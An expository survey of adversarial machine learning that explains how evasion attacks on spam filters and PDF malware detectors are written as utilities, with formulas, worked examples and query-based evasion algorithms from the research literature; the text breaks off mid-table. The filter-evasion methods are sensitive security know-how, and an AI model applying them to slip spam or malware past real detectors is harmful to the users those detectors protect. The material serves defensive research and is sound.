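# How an attacker's goal is written as a utility in evasion attacks on classifiers

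## What an evasion attack is and how its goal becomes a formula

An evasion attack alters an input to a trained classifier, without changing the classifier, so that the input gets the wrong label. For example, a spammer misspells words that a filter treats as signs of spam, or adds words that are common in ordinary mail. Researchers have studied such attacks since at least 2004, first on spam filters and later on malware detectors, image classifiers and fraud detection. To design or test an attack, they have to write the attacker's goal as a utility, which the attacker maximises, or as a loss, which the attacker minimises. They must choose which goal to model, because a spammer who wants to change as few words as possible will send a different message from one who wants to be as sure as possible of delivery.

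### Scores, thresholds and errors

A two-class classifier sorts inputs into malicious and legitimate. Each input is represented by x, a list of numbers called features. In a simple spam filter, each feature is 1 if a certain word occurs in the message and 0 if it does not. The classifier computes a continuous score g(x), called the discriminant function, and compares it with a threshold. Here a higher score means "more like spam" and the threshold is zero, so a message with g(x) < 0 reaches the inbox and any other goes to the junk folder. The decision boundary is the set of inputs whose score equals the threshold. An altered input's margin is how far its score is past the threshold.

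Many spam filters are linear, which means g(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + w₀. Each word i has a weight wᵢ, which is positive if the word suggests spam and negative if it suggests ordinary mail, and w₀ is a constant.

Such a filter can put a legitimate message in the junk folder (a false positive) or let a spam message into the inbox (a false negative). Evasion attackers nearly always want false negatives.

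An attacker who can reach the training data can instead poison it, planting misleading examples so that the classifier learns the wrong rule. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) called attacks on the training process causative and attacks that leave it alone exploratory, and both terms are still used. In its poisoning example, a spammer first sends harmless messages built from the words of a planned advert, so that a filter retrained on them lets the advert through, whereas an evasion attacker would rewrite the advert.

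### What "get past the filter" leaves open

An attacker whose only goal was to get past the filter could send an ordinary letter, which would pass but sell nothing. The goal must therefore include a manipulation cost, which is the effort, money or usefulness the attacker gives up by changing the input. Barreno and colleagues point out that an obfuscated message may bring in fewer sales, which limits how much obfuscation is practical.

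It also needs a definition of success, such as getting one particular message into one inbox or achieving a high delivery rate over a whole campaign, and an assumption about what the attacker knows. An attacker who knows g can calculate the best change. Without that knowledge, the attacker has to probe the filter with test messages, or train a stand-in classifier (a surrogate model) and hope that whatever fools it also fools the real filter, which researchers call transfer. The same utility then leads to different attacks, because the attacker is working from an estimate of g.

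Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, organized these questions into a model of the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. They assume the attacker acts rationally, so a designer who has specified all three can derive the optimal attack and test a classifier against it before deployment.

- The goal is an objective function. Its form depends on the kind of harm the attacker wants and on how specific the attack is.
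- Knowledge covers the training data, the feature set, the learning algorithm and type of decision function, the parameters of that function, and any feedback, such as the labels the classifier returns for test queries.
- Capability covers whether the attacker can influence training or only use, whether the attack shifts the proportions of the two classes, how many samples of each class the attacker controls, and which features can change and how far. A malicious sample has to go on working after the change.

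In the spam example of Biggio and colleagues, the attacker knows everything about a linear filter, including its weights, and may insert or obfuscate up to n_max words in each spam message but cannot change legitimate mail. The stated goal is to maximise the percentage of spam that the filter lets through, but the optimisation instead finds the lowest score g that each message can reach with n_max changes. To reach it, the attacker goes through the words from the largest absolute weight to the smallest, obfuscates those that are present and have positive weight, inserts those that are absent and have negative weight, and stops after n_max changes.

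The substitution doesn't change the percentage, because if any permitted change brings a message below zero, the change that gives the lowest score does too. But the lowest-scoring message often lies well past the boundary, and the extra distance doesn't raise the percentage. That distance helps the attacker only if their understanding of the filter may be wrong, an argument developed in studies of PDF malware detectors.

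### Which errors, and on which inputs

Barreno and colleagues define a cost function C(x, f(x), y), where f(x) is the classifier's label for x and y is the true label. A negative cost is a benefit. For simplicity, they assume that whatever the defender loses, the attacker gains. They show how the function depends on the type of attack. An integrity attack lets hostile inputs through, so the defender's cost comes from false negatives. An availability attack makes the system unusable for legitimate users, usually through false positives, and the cost comes from those errors. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) added privacy attacks, which extract confidential information from the learner.

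In an attack on the score g, changing the goal from integrity to availability reverses the sign of the utility. An integrity attacker starts from a malicious x and lowers g, while an availability attacker would start from a legitimate x and raise it. But outsiders can rarely edit other people's legitimate mail. Barreno and colleagues found few availability attacks on the learning component of a trained classifier, and suspected that an attacker without access to training has easier ways to cause a denial of service.

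The formula also depends on the attack's specificity. An attacker with a single message lowers g for that message. For a whole campaign, Biggio and colleagues have the attacker maximise the fraction of malicious samples that pass, which is an average over all of them. Barreno and colleagues describe an attacker who has several spam campaigns, has no preference among them, and needs only one to work. That attacker searches over starting messages as well as changes, so a single weak spot in the filter is enough. Both papers use the word "indiscriminate" for attacks of this broad kind, although the two objectives can rank two filters differently because the first is an average and the second a best case.

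With more than two classes, an attacker may want any wrong label or one particular wrong label t. Suppose the classifier computes a score gₖ(x) for each class k and picks the class with the highest score, and the true class is y. To get any wrong label, the attacker needs some other class's score to exceed g_y(x). To get t, the attacker needs g_t(x) to exceed the score of every other class. Getting t is at least as hard, since any input that gets the label t also gets a wrong label. With two classes, the two goals are the same because there is only one wrong label.

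### The official vocabulary

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a standard terminology for this field. The 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), groups attacks on predictive systems, including classifiers, by three attacker goals: availability breakdown, integrity violation and privacy compromise. For generative systems, it adds misuse. Evasion falls under integrity violation, which the report defines as interference that forces a system to "misperform against its intended objectives" and produce predictions that suit the attacker.

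The capability that defines evasion is testing data control, the power to modify inputs once the model is in use. Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole system, while in a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about it and may at most be able to send queries. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as a network's architecture but not its parameters.

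Sources define a "targeted" attack differently. Barreno and colleagues use the term for an attack aimed at particular inputs, as do Biggio and colleagues. In NIST's account of evasion, a targeted attack aims for a particular wrong label, and an untargeted attack aims for any wrong label.

None of these terms specifies the attacker's utility. For example, Vassilev and colleagues describe, as white-box evasion, both attacks that look for the smallest change and an attack that minimises the discriminant function to reach maximum confidence.

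### From a stated goal to a bound on the damage

Laskov and Kloft (2009), in *A framework for quantitative security analysis of machine learning*, proposed to specify the learning model and the attacker's constraints formally, compute the optimal attack under them, and derive an upper bound on its impact. The first two steps serve to derive this bound, which covers every attack that obeys the constraints. Without it, a defender who has seen some attacks fail does not know whether a cleverer one would succeed.

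In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2012) studied a poisoning attack rather than an evasion attack. The detector keeps a running centre of recent normal data and raises an alarm when a new point lies too far from it. The attacker feeds it points that it accepts, gradually dragging the centre towards the place where the real attack will land. Kloft and Laskov found that this works well when nothing restrains the attacker, but that suitable outside constraints put a strict upper limit on the attacker's gain. The conditions they studied included limited control over the traffic and a cap on the false positive rate.

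The procedure also applies to evasion, although the mathematics of that case does not. In the spam example of Biggio and colleagues, the optimal attack on a linear filter can be computed exactly, and repeating the computation for increasing values of n_max shows how quickly the filter degrades. No attacker under the same word limit can do better on those test messages, but the result does not cover a spammer whose limit is even one word higher than the designer assumed.

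### Three general forms

Most utilities for evasion are versions of three formulas. Let x be the original malicious input and x′ the altered one, which must be an input the attacker can actually produce. Let c(x, x′) be the manipulation cost, d(x, x′) the distance between the two inputs, and B the budget, a hard limit on that distance.

The minimum-cost attack is the cheapest change that gets the wrong label:

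minimise c(x, x′) subject to g(x′) < 0

When the cost is a distance, researchers call the attack a minimum-norm attack. If the features are continuous, the solution lies practically on the decision boundary, because moving further raises the cost without increasing the attacker's gain.

The maximum-confidence attack spends the budget on making the classifier as sure as possible of the wrong label:

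minimise g(x′) subject to d(x, x′) ≤ B

The last form weighs what the attacker earns against what the change costs. Let V be the value of success and P(x′) the attacker's estimate of the probability that x′ passes:

maximise V · P(x′) − c(x, x′)

An invented example shows how much the three can differ. An e-mail has a score of 2.5, and the attacker can make up to five word changes, which lower the score by 1.5, 1.2, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. Each change costs 1, and delivery is worth 8. The attacker is uncertain about the filter and estimates the chance of delivery as 1/(1 + e^g), where g is the score. This chance is one half at the boundary and rises as the score falls.

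| Words changed | Score g | Chance of delivery | Expected gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 0.08 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.27 | 1.2 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.55 | 2.4 |
| 3 | −1.1 | 0.75 | 3.0 |
| 4 | −1.7 | 0.85 | 2.8 |
| 5 | −2.1 | 0.89 | 2.1 |

The minimum-cost attack stops after two changes, with a margin of 0.2. The maximum-confidence attack, with a budget of five changes, makes all five and reaches a margin of 2.1. Expected gain minus cost is highest at three changes.

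Much of that disagreement comes from the attacker's uncertainty. If the attacker knows the filter exactly, the chance of delivery is 0 before the boundary and 1 after it, so gain minus cost also peaks at two changes, where it is 8 − 2 = 6. But if delivery were worth less than 2, an attacker maximizing gain minus cost would leave the message alone, while a minimum-cost attacker would still cross the boundary, whatever the cost.

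### Turning a constraint into a penalty

Many optimisation methods handle a single function more easily than a function with a side condition. The usual remedy is to drop the condition and charge for breaking it. The minimum-cost attack becomes:

minimise c(x, x′) + λ · max(0, g(x′))

Here λ is a positive number that sets the size of the penalty. The penalty term is zero once the input has crossed the boundary, so moving the input further doesn't reduce it.

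Whether the attack succeeds depends on λ. For the e-mail above, λ = 2 gives totals of 5, 3 and 2 for no change, one change and two changes, so the attacker makes two changes and the message gets through. With λ = 0.5, making no change gives the lowest total. With λ = 0.8, a single change does, but it leaves the score at 1.0, so the message still goes to the junk folder. In practice, the attacker tries several values of λ and keeps the smallest change that gets past the classifier. Vassilev and colleagues note that the Carlini-Wagner attack, a well-known attack on image classifiers, uses this penalty method.

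The attacker can convert a budget in the same way, by minimising g(x′) + λ · d(x, x′), where λ is the penalty per unit of change. On a linear filter, the attacker then makes every change that lowers the score by more than λ, which for the e-mail means two changes at λ = 1 and four at λ = 0.5. When g is not linear, some budgets may have no matching λ, so the two versions are not always interchangeable. Projected gradient descent, another common method, keeps the budget as a hard limit by moving the altered input back to the permitted region after each step.

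All of these formulas describe an attacker who looks for the best available change, but Huang and colleagues doubt that real attackers do this. They treat near-optimal cost as a stand-in for the true objective, which is to find an input that gets past the classifier at an acceptable cost within a small number of queries. In their view, the attacker can stop searching after finding one. Real attackers also have to submit an actual e-mail, not a list of features, and some lists of features don't correspond to any e-mail.

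A little field evidence suggests that attackers do not always use optimisation. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, without using optimisation. A hundred samples from one product cannot show how attackers behave in general, and a designer may still want to test against the optimal attack as a worst case.

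## Spam filters: the gain from a delivered message minus the cost of changing it

By 2004, spammers could get past the usual filters, and when engineers updated a filter to catch one trick, spammers switched to another. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modelled this contest as a game between a classifier and an adversary. The spammer's utility is a fixed gain for each spam message that reaches an inbox, minus the cost of every change made to get it there.

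### The two utilities

Write + for spam and − for legitimate mail. Let C be the filter, A the spammer's rule for altering messages, and P(x, y) the probability of a message x whose true class is y. The spammer's expected utility is

U_A = Σ P(x, y) · [u_A(C(A(x)), y) − W(x, A(x))]

The sum runs over all possible messages and both classes. The first term in the brackets is the spammer's utility from the label the filter gives the altered message. W(x, x′) is the manipulation cost, the sum of the costs of the individual changes. The spammer cannot alter legitimate mail and earns nothing from it, so the relevant gain is from getting a blocked spam message delivered, V = u_A(−, +) − u_A(+, +), where the first sign is the filter's label and the second is the true class.

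The filter's owner has a separate utility:

U_C = Σ P(x, y) · [u_C(C(A(x)), y) − cost of measuring the features used]

Measuring features takes almost no resources in spam filtering, though it can be expensive in counter-terrorism, another application Dalvi and colleagues had in mind. In their experiments, the filter's owner gets 1 for each correct label and −1 for each missed spam message. The owner gets −10, −100 or −1,000 for each legitimate message sent to the junk folder, depending on the experiment.

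Barreno and colleagues had assumed that the attacker gains whatever the defender loses. In the spam filter model, the two utilities can rise or fall together, and a loss to the attacker need not benefit the defender. If disguising a message lowers the spammer's utility by 2 and the filter still blocks it, the filter's owner gains no more than from blocking the original.

### The cheapest disguise

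The filter is naive Bayes, a standard spam classifier at the time. It estimates from training mail how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate messages, and treats the words as independent of each other within each class. Every word then adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, the logarithm of how many times likelier the message is to be spam than legitimate. The filter compares the log-odds with a threshold that depends on the owner's utilities:

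gap(x) = ln [P(+ | x) / P(− | x)] − ln [(u_C(−, −) − u_C(+, −)) / (u_C(+, +) − u_C(−, +))]

This gap is the filter's discriminant function g(x). The filter sends a message to the junk folder if the gap is positive and delivers it otherwise. With a false-positive penalty of 10, the second logarithm is ln(11/2), so the filter blocks a message only if it is more than 5.5 times as likely to be spam as legitimate. A penalty of 1,000 raises that threshold to 500.5. A higher penalty therefore makes the spammer's job easier, because it shrinks the gap for every spam message.

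To get a blocked message through, the spammer has to lower its score by at least gap(x). Suppose the spammer can only add words. Adding word i lowers the score by rᵢ and costs cᵢ, and δᵢ is 1 if the spammer adds it and 0 if not. The cheapest disguise solves an integer program, an optimisation problem whose variables must be whole numbers:

minimise Σ cᵢδᵢ subject to Σ rᵢδᵢ ≥ gap(x), with each δᵢ equal to 0 or 1

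Dalvi and colleagues call the solution the minimum cost camouflage of x. Their general version also covers replacing one word with another. It has a variable for every possible new value of every feature, and allows each feature at most one new value.

The spammer then uses the camouflage if it costs less than V, and otherwise leaves the message unchanged. The spammer also leaves unchanged any message that the filter already passes.

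Suppose a message's score must fall by 2.5 for the filter to deliver it, and the spammer can add three words that lower the score by 1.5, 1.0 and 0.8, at a cost of 1 each. The first two words together lower it by exactly 2.5, and no other pair is enough. If delivery is worth 20, the spammer adds those two words for a utility of 18. If delivery is worth only 1.5, adding them would give a utility of −0.5, so the spammer sends the original message, which is blocked, for a utility of 0.

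The disguised message lies exactly on the decision boundary, with a margin of zero. The third word would raise the margin to 0.8, but it would cost 1 and add no gain, because the spammer in this model knows the filter perfectly. If the spammer had overestimated the effect of either word by 0.1, the filter would block the message and the spammer would lose 2. The filter's owner could also block the message by moving the threshold slightly. Researchers on PDF malware detectors later took up this weakness.

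When all words cost the same, the spammer can add the most effective ones first. When costs differ, starting with the word that lowers the score most per unit of cost can make the total higher than necessary. Suppose the gap is 3, one word lowers the score by 2 at a cost of 1, and another lowers it by 3 at a cost of 2. The first word gives more per unit of cost but doesn't close the gap, and adding the second brings the total cost to 3. The second word alone would close the gap at a cost of 2.

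Finding the best combination is a version of the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Dalvi and colleagues round the scores to whole units and use dynamic programming, which solves the problem for small gaps first and uses those answers to solve it for larger ones. They also show that if even the best word lowers the score by less than gap(x)/V per unit of cost, no disguise is worth its cost. In the example with V = 1.5, the best word lowers the score by 1.5 per unit of cost and gap(x)/V is 1.67, so the spammer can give up without searching.

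### A classifier that anticipates the disguise

If the owner knows the spammer's costs and gains, the owner can work out which disguise the spammer would choose for any message. Dalvi and colleagues used this to build a second classifier. Of all the probabilities in naive Bayes, the attack changes only one, the probability of seeing a given message x′ if it is spam. The new classifier replaces it with

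P_A(x′ | +) = Σ P(x | +), summed over every x for which A(x) = x′

The sum covers every original message that the spammer would have turned into x′. It includes x′ itself if the spammer would have sent that message unaltered, either because naive Bayes already passes it or because any change that would get it past the filter costs more than the spammer would gain from its delivery.

In the example with V = 20, suppose the filter receives the message with both added words. It could have come from four originals: the message as received, or the message without the first word, the second word, or both. For each of the last three, adding the missing words is the lowest-cost disguise. Suppose the first word occurs in 2% of spam and the second in 5%. Because spam without these words is far more common than spam with them, the probabilities of the four originals add up to 1,000 times the probability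 of the message as received. This raises the log-odds that the message is spam by 6.9, and the filter sends it to the junk folder.

Listing every original message that could have been disguised as x′ would take too long for real messages. Dalvi and colleagues proved that if x′ is the lowest-cost disguise of a message, it is also the lowest-cost disguise of any version of that message with only some of the changes made. They can therefore look first for originals that differ from x′ in one word. In their experiments, counting only those gave a good enough estimate.

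The method depends on the minimum-cost attack being predictable, though Dalvi and colleagues do not say so explicitly. A spammer uses the filter's weights and the costs of changing a message to find the lowest-cost version that passes. If the spammer sends that version, the owner can use the same weights and costs to work backwards, with almost no doubt about how the original was changed.

### Results on real mail

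The Ling-Spam collection contains 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages that the list received. Dalvi and colleagues set the gain from delivery at 20. In the simplest scenario, the spammer can only add words, at a cost of 1 each. In another, each added character costs 0.1, as if the spammer paid for bandwidth. In the last, to preserve the meaning of the advert, the spammer can only replace words with synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database, at a cost of 1 each. The table gives the number of spam messages each classifier missed when the false-positive penalty was 10.

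| Spammer's method | Naive Bayes | Anticipating classifier |
|---|---|---|
| No changes | 94 | not tested |
| Adding words, cost per word | 481 | 93 |
| Adding words, cost per character | 477 | 94 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Adding words got every spam message past naive Bayes. The classifier that anticipates the attack missed about as many spam messages as naive Bayes had missed before the attack. Most of the messages it missed were probably ones that naive Bayes already let through, so this spammer had no reason to change them.

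Naive Bayes put two legitimate messages in the junk folder in each scenario. The anticipating classifier made no such errors when the spammer added words, and one when the spammer used synonyms. Dalvi and colleagues explain that spammers disguise their messages when doing so is worthwhile, so a message that looks openly like spam is likely to be legitimate.

Replacing words with synonyms was a weaker attack on naive Bayes, since few words have useful synonyms, but it did more damage to the anticipating classifier. The comparison with the 94 is rough because the filter in this scenario counts how often each word occurs, while the others record only whether it occurs. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) tested neural-network filters and found that synonyms had even less effect, barely reducing accuracy, because the attack changed only a few words. Deleting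 spam-related words worked much better. The two results do not conflict, because Dalvi and colleagues gave their spammer up to 20 replacements and full knowledge of the filter's weights.

Rewriting spam has also become cheaper. Josten and Weis (2024), in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails*, point out that large language models are a cheap way to do it. This lowers W for every message, so more messages become worth disguising. However cheap the software, a rewrite can still lose the spammer sales by making the message less persuasive.

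### Spammers who depart from the model

Dalvi and colleagues assume that each side knows all of the other's costs and gains, and that the spammer knows the naive Bayes model exactly. They concede that this is unlikely in practice, but think each side could make a rough guess. They also assume that the spammer believes the filter is still naive Bayes. *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2018) describes the result as the first two steps of a longer exchange. The spammer responds to the original filter and the owner responds to the spammer, but the spammer never responds to the new filter.

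Under these formulas, a spammer who knows about the anticipating classifier could respond by sending the example message unaltered. Disguising it would have cost less than the gain from delivery, so the classifier's sum includes no original spam message that would have led to it. The message therefore gets zero probability as spam and goes to the inbox. The spammer's utility is 20, compared with 18 if the message had been disguised.

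The spammer can instead move the message further past the boundary. The cheapest disguise contains only necessary changes, because leaving out an unnecessary one would save money. Suppose the spammer in the example has a fourth word that lowers the score by 0.7, and adds all four. The score falls by 4.0, which leaves a margin of 1.5. Naive Bayes would now pass the message even if any one of the four words were removed, so the message cannot be the cheapest disguise of any other message. The anticipating classifier therefore gives it the same score as naive Bayes and lets it through. The spammer pays 4 for the words and is left with a net gain of 16. Dalvi and colleagues tested neither response, but both follow from their equations. Both work because the spammer stops minimising cost against the old filter.

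In *Adversarial classification*, Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018) consider the assumption of shared knowledge unrealistic in security work and replace it with probabilities. Their classifier also sums over possible original messages, but it weights each by the estimated probability that the spammer would turn it into the message seen. To estimate these weights, they simulate many spammers with randomly drawn gains, costs and beliefs about the filter, and count how often each change is the spammer's best choice. With shared knowledge, every weight would be 0 or 1, as in the sum used by Dalvi and colleagues.

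Naveiro and colleagues tested this on 4,601 e-mails described by 54 words, with a spammer who could add at most one word. In one experiment, they varied the spammer's estimate of the chance of being caught. When that estimate was close to what the filter's owner assumed, the probabilistic classifier and the one built on shared knowledge did about equally well, provided the owner did not assume too much uncertainty. As the estimate moved away, the classifier built on shared knowledge lost accuracy, while the probabilistic one's accuracy stayed above 0.89, or above 0.87 when the deviations did not follow the kind of distribution built into it. The test is mild because the spammer can add only one word. With n words and no restriction on the attack, there are 2ⁿ possible manipulations, so the researchers need sampling shortcuts for larger cases.

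Dalvi and colleagues also ran their game for more rounds in the scenario where the spammer adds words. After each round, the spammer trained a new naive Bayes model on the current filter's labels and computed the lowest-cost disguises against that model. The filter's owner then anticipated those disguises. The anticipating classifier beat plain naive Bayes in every round, but the game did not converge, and the owner's utility alternated between two values.

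The alternation comes from the spammer's choice of words. In one round, the spammer adds the words most typical of legitimate mail. These words now appear in a lot of spam, so in the next model they no longer count as signs of legitimate mail, and the spammer switches to others. Once the first words are out of use in spam, they become typical of legitimate mail again, and the spammer goes back to them.

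A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own. Dalvi and colleagues state, without printing the proof, that one always exists if every alteration is either impossible or costs exactly 1. They expect computing an equilibrium to be intractable in general, because the number of possible strategies grows doubly exponentially with the number of features. Later game models, which researchers have applied to fraud detection and other problems, let the attacker respond to the defence.

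### Finding a cheap disguise by queries alone

A real spammer usually cannot see the filter's weights, and guessing them works poorly. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes a test in which the author added random words to a spam message without any feedback from the filter. Only 0.04% of the modified messages got through. An attack that used feedback on which messages were delivered did work, though the author judged it impractical.

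Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, asked how much a spammer could achieve with feedback and nothing else. Their spammer can send any message to a test account behind the filter and see whether it arrives, which they call a membership query. The spammer also starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes. The cost of an altered message x′ is its weighted distance from the ideal advert x:

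c(x, x′) = Σ cᵢ · |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|

A filter's minimal adversarial cost is the lowest adversarial cost of any message it passes. Finding a message with exactly that cost may take too many queries, so Lowd and Meek also accept a k-approximation, a passing message whose cost is at most k times the minimum. The number of queries must be polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

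This is a minimum-cost attack, so the utility contains no gain from delivery and no cost limit above which the spammer gives up. Li and Vorobeychik later added such a limit, and in their version the spammer sends the original message if even the lowest-cost disguise exceeds it.

For a linear filter whose features can take any value, the spammer can get as close to the minimum as desired. The algorithm has four steps:

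1. Start from the blocked message and change its features, one at a time, to the values in the passing message. At some point the label flips. The feature changed last must have a weight other than zero, and the direction of the change shows whether the weight is positive or negative.
2. Search along that feature, halving the interval each time, until the message lies almost exactly on the boundary. Then step back by one unit, so that the distance to the boundary along this feature is known.
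3. From there, change each of the other features until the label flips. A feature that needs four times as large a change has a quarter of the weight. If even a very large change has no effect, treat the weight as zero.
4. Take the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost. Starting from the ideal advert, change only that feature until the message passes.

Changing a single feature is enough because the score and the cost are both linear. Suppose the gap is 2.5, one feature lowers the score by 0.5 per unit at a cost of 1, and another lowers it by 0.3 per unit at a cost of 0.5. Changing only the first would cost 5, and changing only the second would cost about 4.2. Any mixture costs more than the second alone. This assumes that the attacker can change the feature as much as necessary, which is possible for few features of a real e-mail.

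Words are harder, because a word is either in the message or not. The spammer cannot approach the boundary in small steps, so it may be impossible to measure a word's weight. Lowd and Meek proved that even deciding whether a word can ever change the label is NP-complete, like the knapsack problem. A word with a tiny weight can change the label only if some combination of the other words brings the score within that weight of the threshold, and finding one may require trying an enormous number of combinations.

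The spammer can still find a good disguise without learning the weights, as long as every change costs the same. The search starts from the message that passes the filter, which differs from the ideal advert in many words. The spammer first undoes any change the message doesn't need to pass, then looks for two changes that a single new one can replace. Each undone change or replacement lowers the cost by 1, and the spammer repeats both steps until neither is possible.

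The final message has at most twice as many changes as the minimum needed to pass the filter. If a passing message had fewer than half as many changes as the final one, its most useful change would help more than the final message's two least useful changes combined. The spammer could then have replaced those two changes with that one, and the search would not have stopped.

To test this, Lowd and Meek trained two linear filters that fit their weights differently, naive Bayes and a maximum entropy model, on 500,000 Hotmail messages labelled by their recipients. Both filters used almost 290,000 features, but the simulated spammer could change only words from a list, at a cost of 1 per word. They ran the search 1,000 times for each combination of filter and word list.

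| Filter | Word list | Median words changed | Median cost relative to the minimum | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 dictionary words | 23 | 1.136 | 261,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 frequent words | 34 | 1.105 | 25,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 random words | 31 | 1.120 | 23,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 23,000 dictionary words | 10 | 1.167 | 119,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 frequent words | 12 | 1.108 | 10,000 |
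| Maximum entropy | 1,000 random words | 12 | 1.158 | 9,000 |

The worst result had a cost 1.5 times the minimum, well below the guaranteed factor of 2. The maximum entropy filter took fewer changes to evade because it had more words with large weights. The figures exclude runs in which the spammer never found a first word that changed the label, which were 16.3% of the runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% of those against the maximum entropy filter. Lowd and Meek think a real spammer could usually get around this by starting from a different pair of messages.

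In a poster on the work, Lowd and Meek called the algorithms practical. This claim is easier to accept for the cost of the final message than for the number of queries. Even the smallest median means sending 9,000 test messages to disguise one advert, and the largest single search took almost 6.5 million. The utility includes no penalty for these queries, although a provider might notice the traffic and close the account. Later models of fraud detection and content filtering included a penalty for flagged queries. Lowd and Meek did not design the algorithms to save queries, and they expected domain knowledge to reduce the number considerably.

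*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) gives a way to use fewer queries when features are continuous. The spammer narrows down the minimal adversarial cost directly, without estimating the filter's weights. Suppose the blocked inputs form a convex set, so that the straight line between any two of them contains only blocked inputs. Linear filters have this property. The spammer picks a cost and tries every change of exactly that cost to a single feature, upwards and downwards. If the filter blocks all of these inputs, convexity implies that it blocks every other change of the same cost or less, so the minimum must be higher. If one of them passes, the minimum is at most that cost. In an anomaly detector that draws a sphere around normal data, the passing inputs form the convex set instead, and the paper shows that an attacker can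 still find a low-cost disguise efficiently with a different search.

Repeating the test closes in on the minimum quickly. If the spammer initially knows that it lies between 1 and 16, five rounds are enough to find a passing input within 10% of it. On linear filters, one of Nelson and colleagues' algorithms needs fewer queries than Lowd and Meek's method. For convex sets in general, the number of queries needed to learn the whole boundary can grow exponentially with the number of features, but the number needed to find a passing input close to the minimum does not.

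In all of these models, every message that passes the filter earns the attacker the same reward, and only the cost differs. Li and Vorobeychik also define an attacker whose reward grows with the margin by which the message passes. This attacker minimises min(0, g(x′)) + c(x, x′), so a message exactly on the boundary earns nothing. In the example with a gap of 2.5, the two-word disguise would cost this attacker 2 and earn no reward, so the attacker would leave the message unchanged.

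## PDF malware detectors: the highest confidence within a limited number of changes

In those spam models, the spammer knows the filter and every change to a message lowers the spammer's utility, so the best disguise ends on or just past the decision boundary. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, considered this a poor goal for an attacker. Their attacker tries to evade a detector of malicious PDF files by minimising the discriminant function g(x) within a limit on the number of changes.

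A PDF file is a hierarchy of linked objects, which can hold text, images, JavaScript and whole programs, making it a convenient place to hide malicious code. Keywords in the file give the type of each object. The detectors in the study count how often each keyword occurs, compute a score g from the counts, and classify the file as malicious if g is zero or more. Removing an object is likely to corrupt the file, but adding objects is easy because the format lets anyone append a new version to an existing file. The attacker can therefore only raise keyword counts.

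### The threshold argument

Strictly speaking, the attacker only needs a file whose score is slightly below zero. Biggio and colleagues object that the detector's owner can stop such a file by adjusting the threshold slightly. A better strategy, they argue, is to find the file that the detector gets wrong with the highest confidence:

minimise g(x′) subject to d(x, x′) ≤ d_max

This is the maximum-confidence attack, with d_max as the limit on the distance d between the original file and the modified one. For PDF files, d is the Manhattan distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences between the two files' keyword counts. Since the attacker can only add keywords, d equals the number added.

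Suppose a malicious file scores 2.2, and each added keyword lowers the score by 0.5. With five additions the score is −0.3, and with ten it is −2.8, and both versions pass. If the owner then accepts only scores below −0.5, the detector catches the first version but still passes the second. To catch the second, the owner would have to move the threshold to −2.8 or lower.

An attacker who knew the new threshold in advance could have passed it with six additions, at a score of −0.8. The other four additions are a safety margin for an attacker who cannot predict the threshold.

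*Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) presents minimum-norm and maximum-confidence attacks as solutions to one problem with two conflicting aims, a small change and a confident misclassification. In the example, each additional keyword moves the score by 0.5 in the attacker's favor.

In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) call it a misconception that an evasion attack should change its input as little as possible. They argue that the smallest change that flips the label measures how sensitive a classifier is, but that a security test should assume the attacker uses every permitted change to make the classifier as confident as possible in the wrong label. In *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014) write that such a test gives a worst-case bound for the detector.

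Some later studies measure evasion and confidence separately. *A New Formulation for Zeroth-Order Optimization of Adversarial EXEmples in Malware Detection* (2024) reports the share of altered Windows malware programs that get past a detector and the detector's average confidence on those programs. On one detector, that confidence was more than 11% lower with the paper's new attack than with rival attacks. Two attacks with the same evasion rate can therefore leave their files at different distances from the detector's threshold.

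### When the extra margin is worth its price

Biggio and colleagues state the threshold argument in words and do not derive it. A simple model, which is not theirs, shows when it holds. Let T be the threshold that will be in force when the file arrives. The attacker does not know T and treats it as random. A file passes if its score is below T, so

chance of passing = P(T > g(x′))

Any threshold that lets through a file scoring −0.3 also lets through a file scoring −2.8, so lowering the score g never reduces the chance of passing, whatever the distribution of the threshold T. If changes within the limit carry no penalty, an attacker who minimises g does at least as well as with any other choice, and doesn't need to guess how far the owner might move the threshold.

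Other choices may do equally well. For example, an attacker who is sure that the threshold T lies between −0.5 and 0.5 gains nothing by lowering a file's score below −0.5. The proof assumes that the attacker is wrong only about T. If the attacker is also wrong about the scoring function g, the file with the lowest estimated score may not have the lowest real score.

The conclusion changes once each keyword has a price. Suppose T has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, getting the file through is worth 20, and each added keyword costs 1. After n additions the score is 2.2 − 0.5n, and the expected utility is

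U(n) = 20 · Φ(0.5n − 2.2) − n

where Φ(z) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z.

| Keywords added | Score | Chance of passing | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
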